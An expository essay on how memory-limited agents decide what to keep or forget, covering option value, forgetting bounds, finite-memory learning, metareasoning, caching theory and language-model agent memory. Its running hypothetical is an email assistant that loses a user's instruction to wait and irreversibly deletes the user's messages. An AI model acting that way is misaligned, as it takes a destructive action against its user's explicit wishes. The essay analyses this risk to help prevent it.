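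Call the two records A and B, and let Δ be the gain from keeping A rather than B, which may be negative. An agent that sees the cue first keeps A only when Δ is positive. One that has to choose without the cue can only go by the average. The value of the cue is the difference:

E[max(Δ, 0)] − max(E[Δ], 0)

Suppose that keeping A rather than B gains 10 or loses 6 with equal chance. Without the cue, the agent should keep A, for an average gain of 2. With the cue, it keeps A only when A is better, so it gains 10 half the time and averages 5. The cue is therefore worth 5 − 2 = 3. If A were the better record in both cases, the cue would be worth nothing, however informative it was about the task.

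A less reliable cue is worth less, and one below a certain reliability is worth nothing. If the cue in this example is right 80% of the time, keeping A has an expected gain of 6.8 when the cue is favorable and an expected loss of 2.8 when it is unfavorable. By keeping A only when the cue is favorable, the agent gains 3.4 on average, which is 1.4 more than it would gain without the cue. If the cue is right less than 62.5% of the time, the agent should keep A whatever the cue indicates. These figures assume that the agent knows the gains. If it only has estimates, it may rank the records wrongly and lose the benefit. The effort of obtaining the cue may also outweigh its benefit.

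### Deleting a record and setting it aside

Sometimes the agent will learn more after it has made its choice, and then it matters whether it can reverse that choice. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Someone who leaves a wilderness alone can still build on it later, but can't restore it after building. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible choice, and a chance to learn more.

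Deleting the only copy of a record is irreversible in the same way. Suppose keeping a note for the length of a project means a loss of 4, of which 1 falls in the first week. There is a 10% chance that the agent will need the note after that week, and it would then lose 30 if it had deleted the note. If the agent must choose now between keeping the note for the whole project and deleting it, deleting is better, because the average loss is 3 rather than 4. But if the agent will find out at the end of the first week whether it needs the note, waiting until then is better still. It loses 1 for the week and, one time in ten, another 3 to keep the note, which averages 1.3.

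An agent that ignored the chance to learn would put the expected loss from waiting at 4, which is 2.7 too high, and that difference is the option value. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) showed that option value differs from the value of information in the overall decision. Here the value of information is only 1.7, because without the news the agent would have deleted the note at once, for an expected loss of 3.

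An agent can move a record out of view into an archive and still retrieve it later. Lin and colleagues calculate the value of such an archive in the project example. The assistant has kept Quince's status. Maintaining access to Rue's receipt adds 1/32 to its loss, and each reading adds 1/4. If Quince is incomplete, the assistant already knows that Verbena isn't ready, so reading the receipt lowers the expected loss from its decision by only 1/8. If Quince is complete, the receipt settles both Rue and Verbena and lowers that loss by 3/8. The assistant should therefore read the receipt only when Quince is complete, which gives an expected total loss of 7/32, compared with 8/32 without an archive and 9/32 if it reads the receipt every time. With these values, the archive isn't worth maintaining if more than one read in six fails.

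The reliability of an archive matters most for rare and serious cases. In another of their examples, a record has a 1% chance of being relevant and prevents a loss of 1,000 when it is. Storing the record counts as a loss of 1, while deleting it gives an expected loss of 10. Replacing it with a pointer to an archived copy reduces the storage loss to 0.1, but if the archive fails one time in five, the total expected loss is 2.1. Archiving the record is therefore much better than deleting it, but the expected loss is still about twice that of keeping it, assuming that the reader always applies a record it has kept.

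*Beyond Heuristics* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for agent memory that treats deletion as especially risky. Each proposal to add or delete a record comes with an estimate of its long-term value and a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A central policy weighs the proposals and can block a deletion when the uncertainty is too high. The paper offers this as a way to frame the problem, not as an algorithm. The block would help when an agent knows it is unsure what it will need, but not when it is confident and wrong.

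### Unknown tasks and missing losses

All these calculations need probabilities for future tasks and a correct list of losses, and agents rarely have either. Suppose an agent has room for one of two unrelated yes-or-no facts and must later answer a question about one of them. If the question is about the first fact with probability p, keeping that fact gives an error rate of (1 − p)/2, and keeping the second gives p/2. Lin and colleagues point out that if the agent knows only that p is between 0.2 and 0.8, keeping the first fact instead of the second could lower or raise the error rate by as much as 0.3. Planning for the worst case doesn't help, since either choice could lead to an error rate of 0.4.

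An agent can't always learn the missing probabilities from experience. Chen and Cheng describe an agent that releases, holds or retests batches of a product. Its routine logs show whether a batch was sound only if the agent retested it. In one situation where the agent must release or hold a batch, the logs are compatible with either a 10% or a 90% chance that the batch is sound. At 10%, the expected loss is 7.2 for releasing and 0.3 for holding. At 90%, it is 0.8 for releasing and 2.7 for holding. The measurements the agent should keep depend on which probability is right, and the agent could collect such logs for years without finding out.

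Rough estimates may also not be worth making. If the estimated value of each possible store can be off by 1 either way, the store that looks best may be worse than the actual best by as much as 2. Lin and colleagues prove that choosing by estimated value beats a simple frequency-based rule if the room for improvement is more than twice the largest estimation error, plus an allowance for the search's errors and the extra effort it takes.

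Mistakes in the list of losses are harder to notice. In the project example, Quince's status and Rue's are equally worth keeping only because their penalties are equal. If the penalty for a mistake about Rue went up, Rue's status would become the better one to keep, even though the assistant would need it no more often. A harm missing from the list has, in effect, a penalty of zero. If nobody listed an allergic reaction among the things that can go wrong at dinner, the sesame note is worth nothing by any of these formulas, and an agent that follows them can delete it without increasing its expected loss.

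## Theorems on how much a limited memory must keep

An agent often lacks the probabilities and losses it would need to value each note, but several theorems give limits that hold more generally. In these theorems, the size of a memory is the number of states it can be in, so a memory with room for ten yes-or-no facts has 2^10 = 1,024 states.

### Which histories can share a memory state

Suppose a guest once told you which of sesame, peanuts or shrimp they were allergic to, and you can cook three dishes, each containing a different one of these ingredients. If you remember only that the allergy was to sesame or peanuts, you can safely serve the shrimp. Remembering either of the other two pairs also leaves one safe dish. But if you remember only that the guest is allergic to one of the three, any dish might make them ill.

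*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) gives the general rule. Take one question, such as what to cook, and put all payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. For each history h and action a, let Δ(h, a) be how much worse a is than the best action for someone who knows all of h. A group of histories can share one memory state with a loss of at most ε if and only if there is a single action a with

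Δ(h, a) ≤ ε for every h in the group.

The paper's term for this condition is the exact forgetting boundary. The proof uses the fact that an agent that sees only the question and its memory state has to act the same way after every history that leads to that state. If its loss is never more than ε, the action it takes meets the condition. Conversely, if some action meets the condition, the agent can take it.

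Very different histories can therefore share a state, as long as the same action is best after each of them. What you can forget also depends on which actions you can take. If you could also cook plain rice, and everyone liked it as much as the other dishes, you could forget the allergy completely. If rice had a payoff of 0.9 and a safe plate of another dish had a payoff of 1, forgetting the allergy would reduce your payoff by 0.1.

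The three dishes also show that comparing histories two at a time isn't enough. Any two of the allergies can share a state with no loss, but putting all three in one state gives a loss of 1. The paper's memory system, DeMem, separates histories when its data show that two of them have no good action in common. The theoretical form of this test would never separate the three allergies, even with a spare memory state. DeMem also estimates the worst loss within each group, so it would detect this loss but not remove it.

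The theorem assumes that the agent does not act at random. If you chose among the three dishes by rolling a die, the chance of harming the guest would be 1/3 whichever allergy they had, so the worst expected loss would be 1/3 instead of 1. The paper excludes random choices because the language model in its system always gives the same answer to the same input.

The number of states a decision needs is the smallest number of groups into which the histories can be divided so that each group has an action within ε of the best for every member. This is the covering number, and it is two for the three allergies. The packing number gives a lower bound. It is the size of the largest set of histories in which no two can share a state without a loss of more than ε. If the memory has fewer states than this, two of these histories must share a state, and the loss will be more than ε. The paper states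 this bound for histories that conflict at a loss of 2ε, but its proof also works at ε, which makes the bound stronger.

The lower bound can still be far too low. Suppose there are twenty possible allergies, and for every pair of allergies, one dish is safe only for people with either of them. Any two histories can share a state, so the packing number is 1. But no three histories can share a state, so you need ten states.

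Finding the best grouping is hard even when the agent knows every payoff. Each action is good enough for some set of histories, and K states are sufficient if K of these sets cover all the histories. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-complete, and the known methods for solving it can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. Practical memory systems therefore use shortcuts, which will sometimes waste states or merge histories that should be kept separate.

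Everything so far concerns the worst history in each group, but developers often measure an average. The two can differ greatly when a serious case is rare. If one guest in a thousand has an allergy and you treat all guests alike, your average loss is at most 0.001, but your worst loss is 1. That average would look excellent in a test, even though the memory had dropped the one fact that mattered to the allergic guest.

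The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the question before it chooses a memory state, so it describes retrieval better than compaction. In compaction, the agent writes a summary before it sees the question, so the summary has to work for every question that might come later. Two histories can share a summary only if, for each of those questions, some answer is good enough for both. For example, if a friend might ask you which ingredient to remove from the kitchen before the guest arrives, you have to remember exactly what the guest is allergic to.

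### When nobody knows the payoffs

The forgetting boundary depends on how good each action is. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, instead measure how much an agent could lose by forgetting under any payoffs. Their measure, the value of recall, is the largest factor by which perfect memory could raise the agent's expected payoff, across all ways of assigning non-negative payoffs to the outcomes. Perfect memory means remembering everything the agent has itself seen and done.

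To adapt one of their examples, suppose you inspected a used car last week and have forgotten the result. The car is equally likely to be good or bad, and you get 1 point for buying a good car or turning down a bad one. You would always get 1 point if you remembered the result, which is twice the half point you average without it. No other payoffs make this ratio larger, so the value of recall is 2.

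Their main theorem relates this value to graphs, which are dots joined by lines. Each plan that an agent with perfect memory could follow has a conflict graph, with a dot for each outcome the plan can lead to. A line joins two dots if their outcomes require different actions in situations that the forgetful agent can't tell apart, so that none of its plans allows both outcomes. Each dot gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that any set of dots with no lines between them weighs at most 1 in total. The largest total weight that the whole graph can have is its fractional chromatic number. The value of recall is the highest fractional chromatic number of any plan's conflict graph.

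The weights represent payoffs, adjusted for how likely each outcome is to become available by chance. An agent with perfect memory collects the weight of every dot, while the forgetful agent can collect only from dots with no lines between them, for a total of at most 1.

Berker and colleagues use a ring of five dots to show that the value need not be a whole number. Each dot can stand for a project that shares one switch with each of its two neighbors. Each switch must be up for one of its projects and down for the other. Every morning an assistant learns which of the five equally likely projects is running, then sets that project's two switches one after the other. It earns 1 if both are right, which an assistant with perfect memory always achieves.

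Now suppose that by the time the assistant reaches a switch, it has forgotten the morning's message and anything it has done since. It knows only that the project is one of the two that share this switch. Its best strategy is to pick a fixed setting for each switch, which suits only one of those two projects. Two projects that share a switch can therefore never both succeed, so at most two of the five can. The forgetful assistant earns at most 2/5 on average, and perfect memory improves on this by a factor of 5/2.

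The theorem implies that the value of recall is never between 1 and 2, which matters when an agent's goals are unknown. If none of the conflict graphs has any lines, forgetting does no harm, whatever the payoffs are. If any of them has at least one line, some payoffs put a weight of 1 on each end of that line and 0 everywhere else, and a forgetful agent then gets half of what it could have had. The agent may face very different payoffs, so a high value of recall doesn't predict a large loss. But a value of 1 guarantees that forgetting does no harm, and with any higher value, someone who knows nothing about the payoffs can't assume that the harm will be slight.

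Deciding whether the value of recall reaches a given threshold is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems. Even given the best plan for an agent with perfect memory, calculating how much a forgetful agent would lose by comparison is hard. Even approximating it to within a factor of nearly the square root of the number of outcomes is NP-hard. By contrast, the corresponding problem for facts that the agent never observed is NP-complete, and the value of learning all of them is always a whole number.

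### Learning with only a few memory states

Besides remembering what it already knows, the agent may have to learn from a long series of observations that it can't store. Suppose a coin comes up heads either 60% or 40% of the time, with the two rates equally likely at the start, and the agent has to work out which. If it can keep a running count, it will eventually be almost certain.

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found the lowest error rate that an agent with m memory states can approach, however many observations it makes. The agent moves from state to state according to a rule that stays the same over time but may involve random choices. The lowest error rate is

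P* = [2√(π₀π₁γ^(m−1)) − 1] / (γ^(m−1) − 1).

Here π₀ and π₁ are the starting probabilities of the two hypotheses, and γ is the strength of the evidence. The value of γ is the product of two likelihood ratios, one for the strongest single observation in favor of each hypothesis. Heads is 1.5 times as likely with one coin and tails is 1.5 times as likely with the other, so γ is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

When the two coins are equally likely, the formula for the error rate simplifies to 1/(1 + 1.5^(m−1)). Even after a billion flips, the error rate is 40% with two states, 30.8% with three and 16.5% with five. It falls below 1% with thirteen states, which fit into four bits.

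The rule has to stay the same over time because otherwise the agent could use a clock as extra memory. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, explain that an agent with a clock that doesn't count toward its memory needs only three states to make its error rate arbitrarily small. They consider this result absurd, since keeping track of the time takes memory too.

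Random choices can also take the place of memory. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) showed that for any memory size, there are problems where an agent that never acts at random does barely better than guessing, while an agent with two memory states and some randomness is almost always right. *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) proved that for any problem, some number of extra bits of memory makes up for the lack of randomness. That number may be large, but it doesn't grow with the size of the memory.

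The formula for the lowest error rate applies only if γ^(m−1) is at least as large as the starting odds between the hypotheses. Otherwise the agent makes the fewest errors by ignoring the evidence and always guessing the more likely hypothesis. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of a dangerous fault, so the odds against a fault are 99 to 1, and each reading gives as much evidence as a flip of the coin. With six memory states, γ^(m−1) is 2.25^5, or about 58. This is less than 99, so an agent that minimizes its error rate should not track the fault.

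This conclusion depends on treating all errors as equally bad. If missing a fault is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the calculation is the same as if the two hypotheses were equally likely, and the readings are worth following even with two states.

### Why the best small memory gets stuck

Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, worked out how such an agent should behave if, after each observation, there is a small, constant chance that it must immediately decide which hypothesis is true. As this chance approaches zero, the best achievable accuracy approaches the limit that Hellman and Cover found.

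For the coin, the memory states run from the strongest belief in one hypothesis at the bottom to the strongest belief in the other at the top. Between them, the best rule is to move up one state after heads and down one after tails. At either end, the agent should almost always ignore contrary evidence.

The reason is easiest to see with three states. The agent starts in the middle, with no idea which coin it has, and the first flip takes it to one end. If it stayed there forever, it would be right 60% of the time. It does better if it returns to the middle after one contrary flip in a thousand. At the wrong end, 60% of flips are contrary, and once the agent is back in the middle, the next flip has a 60% chance of taking it to the right end. At the right end, both figures are 40%. The agent is therefore 0.36/0.16 = 2.25 times as likely to switch from wrong to right as from right to wrong,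 and in the long run it is right about 69% of the time.

An agent that left the ends more often would spend more time in the middle, where it can only guess. But never leaving also lowers accuracy. With five states, an agent that follows the best rule is right 83.5% of the time, while one that stays at the first end it reaches is right only 69.2% of the time. Over a short period, an observer could hardly tell these two agents apart, because both would seem to ignore new evidence.

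The order of the evidence can then matter a great deal. In one of Wilson's examples, two agents with four memory states each see the same three signals, one low and then two high. The first agent starts in state 2, drops to state 1 after the low signal, and very probably stays there. The second starts in state 3, drops to state 2, and then climbs to state 4. Each ends up more convinced of what it already believed. Wilson suggests that a similar mechanism may explain why people tend to hold on to first impressions.

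When signals vary in strength, the agent should ignore all but the strongest signal in each direction, provided it expects to see enough of these before it has to decide. This fits Hellman and Cover's formula, in which γ depends on the strength of the strongest signals, not their frequency. An agent that makes the best use of a few memory states may ignore a thousand weak warnings while it waits for a strong one, even though an agent with full memory could add them up until they were conclusive. The version of the paper published in *Econometrica*, *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014), covers many kinds of signals and again finds that the best rule is "sticky" and favors some evidence over the rest.

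These results assume a fact that never changes and an agent with a very long time to learn it. A real agent may have to decide after ten observations, or may be tracking something that changed last week. In either case, being slow to leave an extreme state could do much more harm.

### Keeping beliefs for an unknown task

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a well-known paper called *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, but they proved something much weaker than the title, as Wentworth (2021) explains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. They showed that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same output when the system is in the same state. A device that just copied the state to its output would count as a model in this sense. Their proof also assumed that the regulator could see the state perfectly.

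In Wentworth's repaired version, an agent receives some information, keeps a summary of it, and loses the original. Later it receives more information, which tells it what task it faces, and it has to act on this and the summary alone. The summary should contain as little information as possible while still letting the agent make the best choice in every task.

Wentworth proved that if the possible tasks are varied enough, the summary must contain exactly the agent's posterior distribution, meaning the probabilities it should assign to the possible states of the world given what it first saw. The tasks are varied enough if, for any two different posteriors, the best action differs in at least one task.

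In the sesame example, the two tasters can give four pairs of answers, but these lead to only three posteriors. The probability that the sauce is safe is 0.9 if both say "safe", 0.1 if both say "sesame", and 0.5 if they disagree, whichever of them said "safe".

If you know you will be cooking for the cousin, with the same 5/6 threshold as before, two memory states are enough, one for "both said safe" and one for everything else. If you might instead be cooking for someone who gets only a mild rash from sesame, and who should have the sauce if it is more than 1/3 likely to be safe, you need three states. This is because the cousin's threshold separates a 0.9 chance that the sauce is safe from a 0.5 chance, and the other guest's separates 0.5 from 0.1. A fourth state, to record which taster said "safe" when they disagreed, would never help with either guest.

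The proof has the same two parts. If two histories lead to the same posterior, the same action is best for both in every task, so a summary that distinguished them would keep unnecessary information. If they lead to different posteriors, some task requires different actions, and a summary that merged them would sometimes lead to the wrong action. Wentworth simplifies the proof by assuming there is only one best way to act, but argues that the result would hold without this assumption.

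The theorem doesn't specify the form of the summary, which could be a list of code numbers as long as each number corresponded to one posterior. It also doesn't apply to an agent that has only one task or can look everything up again. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that do their jobs with no apparent model of the world. This is compatible with Wentworth's result, since a system with one fixed job doesn't need to prepare for others.

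A bounded agent usually can't meet Wentworth's standard because it has no room for a full posterior, so it has to risk some loss. The less it knows about its future tasks, the less it can forget without that risk. For example, if you know which guest is coming, you can forget whether the tasters disagreed or both said "sesame", but if either of two guests might come, you can forget only which taster said what.

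The same reasoning applies to the email assistant and the instruction "do not delete anything until I confirm". Consider two histories that differ only in whether the user gave this instruction. If the assistant spends the week sorting and summarizing messages, the best action is always the same in both histories, so they can share a memory state without any loss. The difference matters only when the user asks the assistant to tidy up the inbox. Developers who tested a compaction rule on sorting and summarizing would correctly find that dropping the instruction did no harm on those tasks.

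## Choosing what to think about when choosing also has a cost

Before tidying the inbox, the email assistant could search its old conversations for an instruction to wait. But that takes time, and so would searching for every other instruction the user might have given. Savage's remote digit of π raises the same problem. Rational metareasoning deals with it by having the agent treat each piece of thinking as an action that uses time or other resources, and choose it for its expected effect on the final decision.

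*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to 1968, when J. E. Matheson adapted it from Ronald Howard's work on the value of information. I. J. Good independently proposed it that year as a way to control a chess program's search. Good later distinguished ordinary rationality from "type II" rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*).

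Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, defined the net value of computation as the improvement in the decision minus the cost of the extra computing:

value of computation = expected payoff after thinking − expected payoff of acting now − cost of thinking.

Unlike the value of information, this applies to work on what the agent already has, such as calculating or searching its own records.

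Suppose that deleting old messages has a payoff of 1 if the user allows it and −50 if the user has said to wait. Searching for an instruction to wait reduces the payoff by 0.2 and always finds the instruction if there is one. If the assistant thinks there is a 1% chance that the instruction exists, deleting without a search has an expected payoff of 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49. Searching first, and deleting only if nothing turns up, gives 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79, so the search has a value of 0.30. If the assistant puts the chance at 0.1%, the expected payoffs are 0.949 without the search and 0.799 with it, so the search has a value of −0.15. Searching is better only when the assistant puts the chance above 0.4%.

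The assistant has to estimate that probability itself. If compaction has removed every trace of the instruction from its notes, it may well choose 0.1% and conclude, correctly given its own figures, that searching is a waste of time.

### Why propositions have no fixed claim on attention

An example from Hay and colleagues shows that the value of examining one proposition can depend on an option that needs no examination. In a chess version of the example, a sacrifice is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, an attack is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the player already knows the value of a simple exchange of pieces. Working out whether the sacrifice succeeds and working out whether the attack succeeds each subtract 0.2 from the player's payoff.

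If the exchange is worth 0, the player's best move without further thought is the attack, which is worth 1 on average. Analyzing the sacrifice leads to a better move half the time, for an average gain of 0.25 and a net value of 0.05. The table gives the net value of starting with each analysis, assuming the player then continues in the best way.

| Value of the exchange | Analyze the sacrifice first | Analyze the attack first |
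|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | 0.1375 | 0.2 |
| 1.6 | −0.2 | −0.125 |

The player should think first about the sacrifice in the top row and about the attack in the middle row, and should play the exchange at once in the bottom row. These choices differ even though the sacrifice and the attack are the same in every row. Hay and colleagues conclude that scoring each computation only by its own subject and picking the highest score cannot always give the best choice. Scoring stored notes one by one fails for a similar reason.

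They also prove that an ideal agent performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. With the exchange at 0, perfect information is worth 0.3125, so the average is at most about 1.6. In some problems, a particular run can still last a very long time because the evidence keeps returning to a tie.

All of this assumes a list of things to think about. Horvitz pointed out that the axioms of probability and utility don't specify which propositions to represent, and that engineers usually asked experts to list them. The email assistant can calculate the value of searching for an instruction only if it has already considered that one might exist.

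### The regress

The assistant's calculation takes effort too. If working out whether to search costs 0.3, the assistant would do better in both cases above to search straight away. But to know this it would have to compare the cost of the calculation with the cost of the search, which is another calculation.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the regress with the decision of how much to save for retirement. You could pick an amount, first choose a method for deciding, or first think about how to choose the method, and so on without end. Each step seems to improve on the last for the same reason, but the resulting problem looks less and less like one a person with limited time could face. Russell and Subramanian note that choosing the best sequence of thoughts is often harder than the original decision.

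One practical reply is to estimate the value of each thought as if it were the last one before acting. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this approach around 1990 and used it in an Othello program, with encouraging results. But an agent using it tends to stop thinking too early. In the earlier example of a staircase lamp controlled by two switches, suppose you score 1 point for correctly guessing whether the lamp is on and lose 0.1 points for each switch whose position you work out. Knowing one position doesn't improve your guess, so the one-step estimate for each switch is −0.1 and you never start. Working out both would raise your average score from 0.5 to 1 before subtracting the 0.2 points lost, for a net gain of 0.3.

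Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule calls for more thinking, the ideal policy does too, so the rule may stop too early but never too late. They also tested a less short-sighted rule in Go on a 9×9 board. It stopped simulating games when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against a standard method.

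A formula can also replace the calculation. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, considered a program that improves its answer steadily, with diminishing returns, while a patient waits for treatment. If the answer is worth 1 − e^(−kt) after t seconds and each second of delay costs c, the program should stop when another moment of thinking would gain less than it costs, which is at

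t* = ln(k/c) / k.

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the best thinking time is 9.16 seconds. Doubling c, the cost of delay, cuts it to 2.23 seconds, and if c is as large as k, the program shouldn't think at all. Horvitz and Breese included the time needed to apply the formula, 0.01 seconds in this example, in the total. The formula stops the regress in a small, fixed amount of time, but only if someone already knows k and c.

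Learning is another way for an agent to do in advance most of the work of choosing what to think about. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes thinking as a sequence of choices in which the states are the agent's beliefs, the actions are computations, and the reward for the decision comes only when the agent stops and acts. A system that has practiced on many of these problems can quickly estimate the value of a thought, much as an experienced chess player sees which lines are worth following. But its estimates may be wrong for tasks unlike the ones it practiced on.

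Russell and Subramanian ask which program a designer should install, given the machine and the situations it will meet. An agent is bounded optimal if no other program its machine can run would do better overall. Such an agent doesn't have to justify each thought. Choosing the program may be very hard, but the designer can do it once for thousands of decisions.

Philosophers also ask how to judge an action that results from a sensible way of deciding. On a view that Thorstad traces to Herbert Simon, the action is rational if the deliberation behind it was appropriate. Others, such as Jon Elster, say that at some point you should stop deliberating and accept a satisfactory option. Thorstad objects that this doesn't end the regress, because you can still deliberate about what counts as satisfactory and in what order to look at the options.

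Thorstad thinks we should judge each level separately. A mother who is busy finding money for food may be right to give little thought to a loan and still be wrong to take it. Similarly, an assistant's rule for forgetting may have been the best available, and deleting the user's messages may still have been wrong. This separation is useful to anyone investigating an accident, because defending the rule does not justify what the agent did.

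The regress is fatal only if an agent must show that each piece of thinking is worthwhile before starting it. No agent can do that, but an agent can follow a good habit without first proving that it is good.

### What caching theory proves about recency

A retention policy can be a habit of this kind, and computer scientists have studied the simplest policies mathematically. A cache is a small, fast memory with room for k items. When a program requests an item that isn't in the cache (a miss), the computer has to fetch it from a slower store. If the cache is full, the computer must first evict another item.

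If every miss is equally bad, the best rule is to evict the item whose next request is furthest in the future. László Belady proposed this rule in the 1960s. Bansal, Coester and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-Augmented Weighted Paging*, point out that it requires only the order in which the stored items will next be requested. But a computer usually doesn't have this information.

A common substitute is to evict the least recently used item, on the assumption that the near future will resemble the recent past. If an assistant works on three projects, Quince, Rue and Verbena, in strict rotation and has room for the notes on only two, this rule always evicts the notes it will need next, so every request is a miss. With Belady's rule, the assistant misses only every other request once the cache is full.

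Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan proved in *Amortized efficiency of list update and paging rules* that the recency rule can't do much worse than this. Young, in *The K-Server Dual and Loose Competitiveness for Paging*, gives the exact bound. On any sequence of requests, the misses of the recency rule with k places are at most

k / (k − h + 1)

times the misses of the best possible rule with h places, plus a constant. If both have ten places, the factor is 10. If the recency rule has ten and its rival has five, the factor is only about 1.7. No deterministic rule that lacks foresight can guarantee a smaller factor. With random evictions, the expected factor for two caches of ten places can fall to about 2.9.

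The guarantee covers every possible sequence, but it is little help in choosing a rule, because even a rule that empties the entire cache whenever it is full satisfies the same bound. In practice, recency usually does much better than the worst case. Young's simulations, including one with 692,057 requests from real programs, suggested that good rules usually stay within a small constant factor of the minimum.

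### When some items are costlier to miss

In weighted caching, each item has a weight that measures how much work it takes to recover if it is missing. For example, an assistant might have room for two items but need three in rotation: the user's instruction to wait (W), a note on Quince (Q) and a note on Rue (R). W has a weight of 100 because the assistant has to reread a long conversation to recover it. Q and R have a weight of 1 each.

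Whenever the assistant loads or uses an item, a simple form of Young's GreedyDual algorithm sets that item's credit to its cost. To make room, it subtracts the smallest credit from every item's credit and evicts an item whose credit has reached zero.

| Item needed | Kept by recency | Cost | Kept by GreedyDual, with credits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | W | 100 | W (100) | 100 |
| Q | W, Q | 1 | W (100), Q (1) | 1 |
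| R | Q, R | 1 | W (99), R (1) | 1 |
| W | R, W | 100 | W (100), R (1) | 0 |
| Q | W, Q | 1 | W (99), Q (1) | 1 |
| R | Q, R | 1 | W (98), R (1) | 1 |
| W | R, W | 100 | W (100), R (1) | 0 |
| Total | | 304 | | 104 |

The recency rule always evicts the instruction just before the assistant needs it. GreedyDual keeps the instruction and lets the low-cost notes replace each other. Even when costs differ, it has the same worst-case guarantee that the recency rule has when all costs are equal. *On-Line File Caching*, Young's later paper, extends this guarantee to items that also differ in size.

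GreedyDual would not keep the instruction forever, though. If the assistant went on alternating between Quince and Rue without using W, each miss would reduce W's credit by 1, and after about a hundred misses W could be evicted. This makes sense if being without W is as bad as 100 misses, since keeping it has by then caused about that many. But 100 may be far too low if the assistant, without W, would delete the user's messages instead of rereading the conversation.

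Foresight also helps less when costs differ. Even if the assistant knows exactly when it will next need each item, it doesn't know how often it will need the low-cost ones before it needs W. Keeping W might cause one extra miss or a thousand. Bansal and colleagues give a deterministic rule for this situation that has a total cost of at most ℓ times the minimum, where ℓ is the number of different costs. Earlier work had shown that no deterministic rule can do substantially better.

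Caching theory assumes that a missing item is still in the slower store and that the program requests it by name. The computer therefore always detects a miss and can fetch the item. An agent that deletes the only copy of an instruction can't recover it, and may act without checking whether there was one. The total cost in the table bounds the damage only when neither of these happens.

### Agents with unlimited time

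Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealized reasoning agents. Two of its theories drop the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but neither limits the agent to a fixed amount of memory.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or disproved them, and revises these probabilities over time. The probabilities are like prices in a betting market whose traders are computer programs. The central requirement is that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Savage's bettor could then give each possible value of a remote digit of π a probability of about 1/10, as long as no fast program can predict such digits better than chance.

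At any time a logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many sentences, but the collection keeps growing, and every sentence is eventually included. It therefore never has to drop one sentence to keep another. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory also gives no useful estimate of how much computing a reasoner needs for a given task.

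*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a related idea to decisions. Each hypothesis pairs a recommended action with a promised reward. The agent must test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and follow those whose promises of high rewards prove accurate. It doesn't need an opinion on every proposition, so it can ignore those that don't affect the rewards it could get.

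Neither theory specifies which sentence or hypothesis to drop when there is room for only a thousand, which is the most important question for an agent whose memory is full. Their long-run guarantees also allow any finite period of neglect, so an agent could ignore a warning for its first billion decisions and still satisfy them. Testing hypotheses by experience is dangerous when mistakes are permanent. The hypothesis "the user won't mind if I delete these" may predict a high reward, and the first test of it could destroy the messages.

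### Putting a price on a language model's memory operations

Recent work on language-model agents applies the value of computation to looking things up and revising notes. In Lin and colleagues' extension of the project example, the assistant has stored a correct plan and then learns that Rue's receipt is no longer valid. If it leaves the plan alone, its expected loss is 1/4. Changing only the parts that depend on the receipt brings the loss to zero. Resetting everything to "not ready" fixes Rue and Verbena, but the assistant then repeats Quince's finished work half the time, for a loss of 1/8. Working out which parts of the plan the news affects is therefore worth up to 1/8 more than resetting everything. If the effort outweighs that gain, the reset is better.

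Lin and colleagues also compared ways of using memory on 3,075 questions from three sets of tests, with two models as readers. Saved notes and evidence retrieved from the history each contributed something that the other lacked. The best method varied with the task, and the cost of building a memory was easier to justify when the agent used it many times. The study measured these costs but didn't train the models to weigh them.

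Developers could use such training in the framework from Sun and colleagues, teaching a model to estimate what each addition or deletion is worth. This would apply the approach of *Learning to select computations* to memory. The framework uses these estimates only for changes to the store. The agent chooses what to read by immediate relevance, on the grounds that reading doesn't change the memory. But a bad decision about what to read can also do permanent damage. If the email assistant keeps the instruction to wait but doesn't look it up, the messages are lost even though its memory is intact.

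## Why the loss of a safety-relevant belief can go unnoticed

The email assistant might also completely lose the instruction to wait, even under a retention policy that looks sensible, and the user might not find out until the messages were gone. The argument that this danger is general depends on several claims about how agents value and count their beliefs and what they can notice once a belief is gone. Some of these claims are much stronger than others.

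### Rare needs and large losses

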